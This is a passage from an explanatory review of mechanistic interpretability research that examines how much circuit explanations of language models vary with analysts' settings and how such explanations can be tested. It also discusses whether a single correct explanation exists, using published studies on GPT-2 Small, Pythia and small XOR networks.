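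Whether 42% is enough depends on what the label means. The head favours the previous token far more often than it would by chance, but a reader would probably expect a "previous-token head" to do so nearly every time. The label also came from IOI prompts, while the check used general text, so the head could behave as described in the task and differently elsewhere, just as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small turned out to suppress more than names. If the original label had stated which inputs it covered and how often the pattern should appear, the new measurement could have confirmed or refuted it.

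The second case comes from entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name what one box holds. If the prompt puts an apple in box C and a cat in box D and ends with "Box C contains the", the model should answer "apple". A published analysis of LLaMA-7B sorted 64 heads into four groups and labelled one large group "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to retrieve the contents of the right box. Haklay and colleagues ran their agent and a simpler system that reads a fixed set of results, and both identified several heads in this group that did not consistently do this.

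The trouble here may come from labelling a whole group at once, because a description can fit the group on average and still be wrong for some of its members. Haklay and colleagues make the related point that assigning one function to a single head is ambiguous if the head shows a pattern on only some inputs.

Both of these challenges came from language models, so they don't show how often two people would disagree. The permutation dispute doesn't show this either, because Stander and colleagues already knew the first explanation when they proposed theirs. None of these studies compared explanations that several people wrote independently for the same circuit.

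### How much do the settings matter?

Another approach is to keep the network and software the same and vary the analyst's choices. Even a single choice can matter a lot. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that common measures of faithfulness are very sensitive to details that seem unimportant, such as how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. A faithfulness score therefore partly reflects the researcher's methods.

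Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used that study's software library to vary seven choices at once when analysing GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

Five of the seven ablation methods use one of four types of contrasting prompt and the other two don't need one, which gives 22 combinations of ablation method and contrasting prompt. Combining these with six ways of scoring edges, two prompt formats, five random samples of prompts, four evaluation metrics and three cutoffs for choosing a circuit's size gave 15,840 complete sets of choices, or specifications. Mahale had planned 18,480, but a seventh way of scoring edges crashed every time.

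No circuit met the cutoff for 8,279 of the specifications, and the other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine short claims about where the behaviour mainly sits (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because variation in its output would have been mixed up with variation among the circuits.

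The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications chosen at random lead to different claims. If N is the number of specifications and n is the number that lead to a particular claim, then:

flip rate = 1 − [sum over claims of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose five of ten analyses support one claim, three support a second and two support a third. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. More than two-thirds of the pairs disagree, although half of the analyses support the same claim.

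In Mahale's experiment, 73.2% of the pairs of specifications disagreed. If nine claims had been equally common, about 89% would have disagreed. The two most common claims contradict each other. The first, which 41.1% of the specifications produced, was that the behaviour is distributed and sits mainly in early layers. The second, which 28.5% produced, was that it is sparse and sits mainly in late layers.

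### Would fixing one setting help?

An obvious remedy is for all analysts to adopt the same option for the most important choice. The table shows how often two analysts would still disagree if they made one choice the same way but differed on the others.

| Choice that both analysts share | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
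| Way of scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Cutoff for circuit size | 70.7% |
| Type of contrasting prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The choice of metric affects agreement about the claims most, but most pairs disagree even when they share a metric. The metric explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, however, while the combination of ablation method and contrasting prompt explained 78.8%. Someone who looked only at the circuits would therefore want to standardise the ablation method first, which would barely improve agreement about the claims.

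Circuit size, which analysts set only indirectly through the cutoff and the other settings, has a larger effect than any of the seven choices. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. When the claim also left out size and specified only early, middle or late layers, the rate was 27.1%.

That average understates the disagreement among circuits small enough to explain. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs led to different claims. The average also includes pairs of circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which make up about two-fifths of the same-size pairs and all led to the same claim. That agreement means little, because circuits that large can touch nearly every component in GPT-2 Small, and randomly chosen edges also give a single claim at those sizes.

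The discovered circuits are not arbitrary, since their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of matching sizes. But a typical pair of discovered circuits shared only 4% of their edges, and Mahale found little sign that differing circuits succeeded on the same prompts.

The 73.2% figure may not apply to circuit explanations in general. It comes from one small model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not been run when Mahale published the results. The mix of specifications was also uneven, with comprehensiveness supplying 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%, because circuits almost never failed that metric, while 78% of the cases tested for sufficiency failed.

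The claims also don't describe what any component does. "Mainly in late layers" describes only location, so two analysts could agree on it while giving the same heads different roles, or disagree on it while describing the same algorithm. Mahale's experiment therefore measures how unstable the starting point for an explanation is, but not any further disagreement that arises when people interpret the components.

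### A test for official filings

Mahale's practical concern is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role. Neither provision requires a circuit, but a provider might offer one as evidence. Mahale argues that such a filing is useful only if a second analyst using the same tool on the same system would file something compatible.

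The proposed test requires the provider to list the analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and to publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. The provider then runs all the combinations and finds the share that supports the most common claim. The claim passes if

share of the most common claim ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the analyses have to agree. Mahale also considered tolerances of 10% and 20%, which were chosen for the study rather than taken from the Act. The IOI claim failed at all three because only 41.1% of the analyses agreed. Mahale tried six versions of the claim, written for two audiences at three levels of detail, and all failed. Even the simplest, which had only two possible answers, reached 72.9%.

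With this test, a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the result depends on which settings the provider lists. A provider could leave out defensible settings that give a different answer, or include many similar ones that agree, so someone independent would have to check the list. Passing would show only that the claim is stable, since every method on the list could share the same mistake.

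### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

Some of the instability comes from the prompts used to find the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Méloux and colleagues in which a common form of attribution patching returned markedly different circuits after the prompts were paraphrased. A circuit that changes whenever the analyst rewords the prompts may reflect those prompts more than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

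Their remedy is to run the search 1,000 times on random parts of the dataset and keep only the edges that appear consistently. In each run, every prompt has a fixed chance of being deleted, and the usual software finds a circuit from the prompts that remain. The method certifies that an edge belongs to the circuit if it appears in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, and that it doesn't belong if it is absent from more than that share. The method makes no decision about the remaining edges and leaves them out.

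This yields a mathematical guarantee. An analyst can add, remove or replace up to r prompts, and the certified decisions will stay the same, with 99.9% confidence. The value of r is

r = log(1.5 − required share) / log(chance of deletion), rounded down

With a required share of 0.95 and a 60% chance of deleting each prompt, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one prompt. Raising the chance of deletion to 99% increases r to 59, but each run then uses only about one prompt in a hundred, so the search needs a large dataset to work.

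On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. For IOI, the standard method needed 30% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, and the certified version needed 12.9%. For Greater-Than, the figures were 4% and 1%. On a harder version of IOI, where the test prompts differed from those used to find the circuit, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the standard one. Anani and colleagues report that reusing intermediate results keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

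A smaller and more stable circuit gives the analyst fewer components to explain and less reason to worry that some of them are there by accident. But the guarantee covers only changes to the dataset. In Mahale's experiment, using the same random sample of prompts reduced disagreement about the claims by 0.1 percentage points, and using the same prompt format reduced it by 0.8. The sample may have a larger effect on individual edges, which Mahale's broad claims would not reflect. Still, two analysts could both certify their circuits and explain different components because they chose different metrics or ablation methods.

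## How can an explanation be tested?

Like the disputed "previous-token" label for head 2.6, the claim that head 9.9 in the IOI circuit "copies names" doesn't specify which inputs it covers or how often it has to hold. It also doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. If head 9.9 also copies colours, one analyst might call the claim wrong and another might call it too narrow.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, the single units inside MLP layers. One description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in ordinary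 prose.

To test a description, researchers first have to turn it into a prediction that can fail. The prediction may be about when a component is active, which activations are interchangeable, how the output will change after a swap, or how accurate the network must be.

### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, scored descriptions by how well they predict a neuron's activations, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description. It then gets only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations, a, and the predicted ones, p:

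score = sum of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) / √[sum of (a − mean a)² × sum of (p − mean p)²]

Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". On the tokens "in", "2000", "or" and "2001", the actual activations might be 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the predicted ones 0, 8, 0 and 8. The score is 0.58. If the passages don't include "2001", every prediction is right and the faulty description gets a perfect score of 1.

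Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why high scores can mislead. OpenAI scored each neuron on ten passages, five chosen for their high activations and five at random, so a rare word like "2001" would seldom come up. To look for such errors, Huang and colleagues took 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and, for each, collected sentences that fitted the description and sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on only 64% of the sentences that fitted its description, and only 50% of the sentences that activated it fitted the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

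This method needs little manual work for neurons, because each has one activation per token. An attention head outputs a vector, so an analyst would first have to choose a number to predict, such as the weight the head puts on a name. Even a perfect score wouldn't show what the network does with the activation. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences. The team scored neurons one at a time and left whole circuits to future work, so its results don't show how well the method would work on a known circuit.

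Predicting a number for every token is also expensive. In two cheaper methods, a language model gives yes-or-no answers instead. In detection, it judges whether a passage as a whole activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a form of detection with just 14 passages per feature. It is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to split a model's activations into features. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scoring by detection or fuzzing takes about 4 seconds, compared with 74 for full prediction. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million features costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But detection and fuzzing scores have a correlation of only 0.61 with scores from full prediction, so they aren't a direct substitute.

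A scorer can also do well on the cheaper tests without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The software had cut most of the activating passages so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and found no sign that the models were using this shortcut. Still, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

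Chen addresses this by repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled among the features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one scoring model's average correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after shuffling. The original descriptions therefore improved the model's predictions, though a correlation of 0.331 is still far from accurate.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Testing a whole circuit requires a more exact hypothesis than a list of descriptions. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that starts from two diagrams, one of the network's computations and one of the proposed algorithm. The analyst matches each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, two activations that stand for the same value in the algorithm should be interchangeable, and parts of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm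 shouldn't matter.

In one of Redwood's examples, a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the software can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. It can replace B's activation with the one from (1, 9, 2), and C's with the one from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still give the correct answer. If A instead checks whether the first number is odd, some of these swaps will cause errors.

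The algorithm works back from the output, making every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows and choosing the replacement inputs at random. It then measures how much of the network's performance is left:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − loss after swaps) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

The shuffled loss is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with the wrong answers. If the shuffled loss is 2.0, the loss after swaps is 0.8 and the normal loss is 0.5, the hypothesis recovers (2.0 − 0.8)/(2.0 − 0.5), or 80%.

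Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, which the team had already explained by other means. Two heads were supposed to check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third to check that no bracket closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it described the first two heads in detail, 84% when it described the third in detail instead, and 72% when it described all three in detail. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, which give it more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore outscore a precise one, and scores are comparable only between explanations with similar detail.

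The second trial, on induction heads in a two-layer model, exposed gaps in one of the field's best-known explanations. In a simple version of that explanation, an earlier head supplies the previous token and the induction head matches it against the current one. This version recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the explanation so that the induction head matched three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added other routes for information.

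Results on IOI were less encouraging. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later called them "mediocre" in a comment on the post and wrote that the project's negative results led the team to give up interpretability research. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that the published explanation of modular addition held up quite well. The authors also had trouble interpreting the scores. A few months after publication, one wrote that it was unclear whether a score such as 50% means an explanation is basically wrong or mostly right but missing some details.

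An explanation can score highly and still be wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which of them a component responds to. Leaving something out of the hypothesis can even improve the score. For example, the negative name mover heads in IOI make the right answer less likely. If an analyst declares them irrelevant, the software can scramble their outputs, which may improve the network's performance and make the rest of the explanation look more complete than it is.

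Drawing the diagrams is manual work, and the analyst often has to rewrite the network's computation in a more convenient form first. The number of swaps can also grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Shlegeris suspected that few researchers adopted the method partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

### Changing a variable and predicting the result

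Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when it should. Causal abstraction, whose theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*, also lets an analyst check that the output changes in the right way. The analyst writes an algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and picks two inputs, called the base and the source. The algorithm runs on the base, but with one variable set to its value from the source. The network also runs on the base, but with the matching part's activation taken from the source. This paired swap is an interchange intervention, and the score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

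IIA = number of input pairs where the two outputs agree / number of input pairs tested

Suppose an algorithm for IOI stores the position of the repeated name, first or second, and returns the name in the other position. The base is the usual sentence about Mary and John, where the repeated name is second. The source swaps the first two names, so the repeated name is first. Changing the stored position to "first" makes the algorithm return "John" on the base sentence. The analyst patches the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the source into the base. If the network also returns "John", the pair counts as a match. 85 matches in 100 pairs would give an IIA of 0.85. A rival algorithm that stores the repeated name itself would still return "Mary", because the repeated name is "John" in both sentences.

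The IOI team ran a similar test when it patched these heads, and the result mostly fits the position algorithm, which leaves out only the weaker name signal. But the team reported an average logit difference rather than the share of pairs that matched, so its result isn't an IIA.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. If certain neurons represent years, for instance, copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into the model as it reads "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer "2001". They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they responded to the right words did much better. The layers contained the relevant information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which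 neurons carried it.

Software can do part of the matching. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find where in the network a variable might be, even if the variable is spread over many neurons. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this method with making interchange interventions practical in large language models. *PLOT* (2026) proposes locating the variables with optimal transport instead, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another.

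The analyst still has to supply the candidate algorithms to test, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is no systematic way to choose them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that an analyst who tests the wrong ones may miss the actual structure.

According to *PLOT*, a high IIA supports the match only for the pairs tested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that IIA compares only final outputs, so it doesn't test the algorithm's other variables or the connections between them. The paper also cites a proof that a match is less informative when the method for finding it is very flexible.

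### Proving how accurate the network must be

The tests so far run on samples of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation to prove something about every input. The analyst writes a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a number b, together with a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy can't be lower than b:

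accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

tightness of the bound = b / true accuracy

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. If the explanation covers nearly everything that matters, the bound can stay high even when the proof is short.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. One can prove a network's exact accuracy without this explanation by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but the explanation makes most of those runs unnecessary.

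One of the proofs covers the input 12, 30, 60, 5 by testing simpler sequences instead. These have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 12, 12, 60, 5 and 30, 30, 60, 5. If the network outputs 60 on all of them, the mathematics of one-layer attention guarantees that it also outputs 60 on the original. The table compares three of the proofs, with averages over all 151 networks.

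| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate treatment of attention and copying | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention depends mainly on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof has a tightness of 0.95 and needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first. A bound has to be judged together with the length of its proof, because testing every input gives a perfect bound but explains nothing. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were generally tighter when the network fitted the explanation more closely, so a tighter bound is some evidence of a better explanation.

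A correct explanation can still give a poor bound. Small unexplained errors mostly cancel out in the real network, but the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. A high bound is limited too, because it concerns the network's accuracy, and explaining the network's mistakes doesn't raise it.

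*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that compact proofs can grade an explanation from any source on accuracy and simplicity together. Such proofs have graded the rival explanations of group multiplication, but someone has to devise each one. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies for their task, which involved networks with no MLP layers, and left larger models to future work.

### Explanations that fail on new text

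An explanation can pass every test on the prompts that suggested it and still fail on other prompts. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Chen, found that the explanation of a unit depends on the dataset used to find its strongest activations. Head 10.7 is a mild example. It was first labelled a "negative name mover", but on ordinary text it suppresses more than names. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

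van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores depend on the text. They scored about 250 features at a time in each of two models, changing the source of the text, the random sample, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Average scores hardly moved in most cases, but the scores of individual features did. When the researchers drew a new sample from the same source, the ten features with the best activation-prediction scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets would. Detection had the same problem, although it was the most stable method overall.

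Some of this variation may be real, because a feature can have one clear meaning in an encyclopedia and another in computer code. That doesn't explain the results for two collections of general web text, where the overlap was only 0.68 times that expected by chance. An analyst who uses a single run to pick the best-explained features for a circuit may therefore be picking features that scored well by luck.

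Causal tests can hide failures in a similar way, since a high average may combine prompts where an explanation always works with others where it never does. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates these two kinds of prompts by running interchange interventions between pairs of prompts. In one experiment, a model had to recall which items belonged together, and the hypothesis was that it finds them by their position in the text. The method used 512 prompts, which make more than 130,000 possible pairs, and linked two prompts if the hypothesis predicted the result of swapping activations between them. These links show which prompts the explanation covers. But the sample included only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment didn't test whether the explanation also covers the model's errors.

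### Which tests score the description?

Chen's shuffling suggests a simple way to find out what a test measures: exchange the descriptions of two components and run it again. If the score can't change, the test covers only the choice of components. The standard faithfulness measure fails this check, and so do the measures of necessity and sufficiency that Barez and colleagues propose for circuits:

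necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

If a model normally scores 4, scores 1 without the circuit and scores 3 with only the circuit, both measures are 0.75, regardless of how the components are described. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, but these tests also assess only which components belong in the circuit. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures, without using a description, whether a feature's activating examples have something recognisable in common, for instance by checking whether a reader can spot an example that doesn't belong. This takes fewer resources, but it can't show whether a particular description is right.

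Activation prediction scores the written description, but only the part about when a component is active. Causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and compact proofs can score what a component does, but they test a formal version of the explanation rather than the prose. If an analyst renamed the "position" variable in the IOI algorithm "name" and changed nothing else, the interchange intervention accuracy would stay the same, but the explanation would mislead readers. Whether the prose matches the algorithm therefore has to be checked separately.

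Barez and colleagues suggest testing the prose on people, by comparing how often they predict a model's behaviour correctly with and without the explanation. If people are right 80% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, its utility is 0.2. This test would catch the misleading variable name. But studies with people are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help anyone else.

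A test built for one kind of role can be simpler. The IOI team's copying test had fixed inputs, a criterion for success and a baseline, so it could clearly show if the claim that a head "copies names" was false. But the same test can't score the S-inhibition heads, which don't copy names to the output, so each new kind of role needs its own test.

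## Is there a single correct explanation to agree on?

All of these tests score one explanation at a time, so a different explanation might also pass. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameter values uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations, which are identifiable if only one fits the evidence and meets the accepted criteria. If several contradictory explanations pass, two careful analysts can disagree without either having made a mistake, and better training won't resolve their disagreement.

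Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification and still disagree about either the algorithm or which parts of the network carry it out. Explanations that differ only in wording or detail are not incompatible by this definition.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The team trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Explaining the network requires identifying which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, it combines and which neurons compute them.

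The researchers searched in two directions because analysts use both. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then went through each remaining circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried to place the gates in every possible group of neurons. They kept the placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

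| What the explanation specifies | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Computes XOR without errors on its own | 85 |
| The gates within a circuit | Fit the activations of every neuron | About 536 per circuit, 45,543 in total |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two tested |
| Where the algorithm sits | IIA of 1 | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. The search also undercounted the interpretations because it considered only gates computed by a single neuron.

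As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced it more, but the improvement stopped at about four gates.

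These networks are tiny, and a language model may have less room for alternatives because it has to do so many things at once. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the whole network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

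### One circuit, two readings

Another of the team's XOR networks shows how incompatible interpretations arise. Two neurons in its first hidden layer, here called P and Q, belong to a circuit with 24 valid interpretations. P and Q are most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 |
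| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 |

To read P as a logic gate, an analyst has to choose a cutoff between "off" and "on". With a cutoff of −0.003, P is on unless both inputs are 1, so it signals "not both". With a cutoff of 0.321, P is on only when both inputs are 0, so it signals "neither". Q can have either meaning for the same reason. The network needs both signals, because

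XOR = "not both" AND NOT "neither"

One analyst can therefore say that P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", while another says the reverse. Both readings fit every activation in the circuit and give the right output for every input.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the analyst runs the network on 0 and 0, but copies in P's activation from a run on 0 and 1. If P signals "not both", its value is still true, so the output should stay at 0. If P signals "neither", its value changes from true to false, so the output should become 1.

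When the team ran interchange interventions on this network, every perfect placement put "not both", or its opposite, in Q. The other signal could still be in P or in a third neuron. Four of the 56 XOR formulas tested had perfect placements, with 12 placements between them. The search that started from circuits had found 114,230 interpretations of the same network. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the two searches covered different candidates. The causal test ruled out some readings that fitted the activations, but more than one remained.

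### When any algorithm fits

The XOR search placed each variable in particular neurons. For variables spread over many neurons, distributed alignment search uses an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. These maps are nearly always linear, so they can rotate the activations but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear.

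Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction, one can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
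4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, although the third can fail in theory. The second means that the activations always identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input and use it to compute any value in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can also supply activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. The analyst then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

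The team showed that software can learn such maps in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single variable records which of the two names comes first when they are repeated. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

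The choice of map also changes where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the intermediate results were hard to find in the third layer using linear maps, but could be found in every layer using nonlinear maps.

Linear maps gave a more believable result on IOI. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues advise using them when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, an analyst has to trade accuracy against the map's complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

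Testing on new material exposes some of the overfitting. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training sentences. An IIA therefore means little unless the analyst reports what kind of map produced it. It would also help to know how the same kind of map scores on an untrained model and on unseen names.

### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can compare different circuits and check whether the differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per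 condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared only 38%. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on a new sample of words, so the differences between circuits are weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

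The differences also had little effect on performance. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. These edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

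To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In all six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

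Even so, the circuits for copying weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and included more of the edges in the common-word circuits.

These results challenge Mahale, whose experiment found that claims about a circuit's location change with the analyst's settings. If the software is choosing among equivalent circuits, the claim can change while the mechanism stays the same. Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study and answers it with Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts more often than chance would produce:

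kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each of two circuits is right on 90% of prompts. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, and kappa is 0. If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. Mahale concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated and so can't be versions of one mechanism.

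But the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also have low kappas. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band were almost exactly as accurate on one another's test prompts as on their own. So circuits can have a kappa near zero and still share what the study regards as a single mechanism. The comparison itself may partly explain the low kappa for same-band circuits, because they always come from different runs, each with its own test prompts.

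Mahale's kappa is also hard to interpret for circuits that barely do the task. It stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, while average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95. If a circuit is scored as correct whenever it ranks the correct name above the other one, an accuracy of 0.51 is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will have unrelated errors whatever their mechanisms.

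The two studies' results don't conflict, because they measure different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed, changed the words and measured average accuracy. Mahale kept the task fixed, changed the method and measured agreement on each prompt. Two circuits can have the same average accuracy but make different errors, especially if each leaves out different minor edges of the same mechanism. They could also reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms, so equal accuracy doesn't show that they share one.

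The copying study has some more direct evidence. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, they made these swaps in the full model, so the result supports a common mechanism in the model but doesn't show that any two extracted circuits compute the answer the same way. Mahale's circuits haven't had a comparable test. Swapping activations between pairs of these circuits would be more informative than kappa.

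### Separate groups of neurons with the same effect

In many interpretability demonstrations, researchers intervene on a chosen group of neurons and report that the model's answer changes. For example, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but removing other groups might have the same effect.

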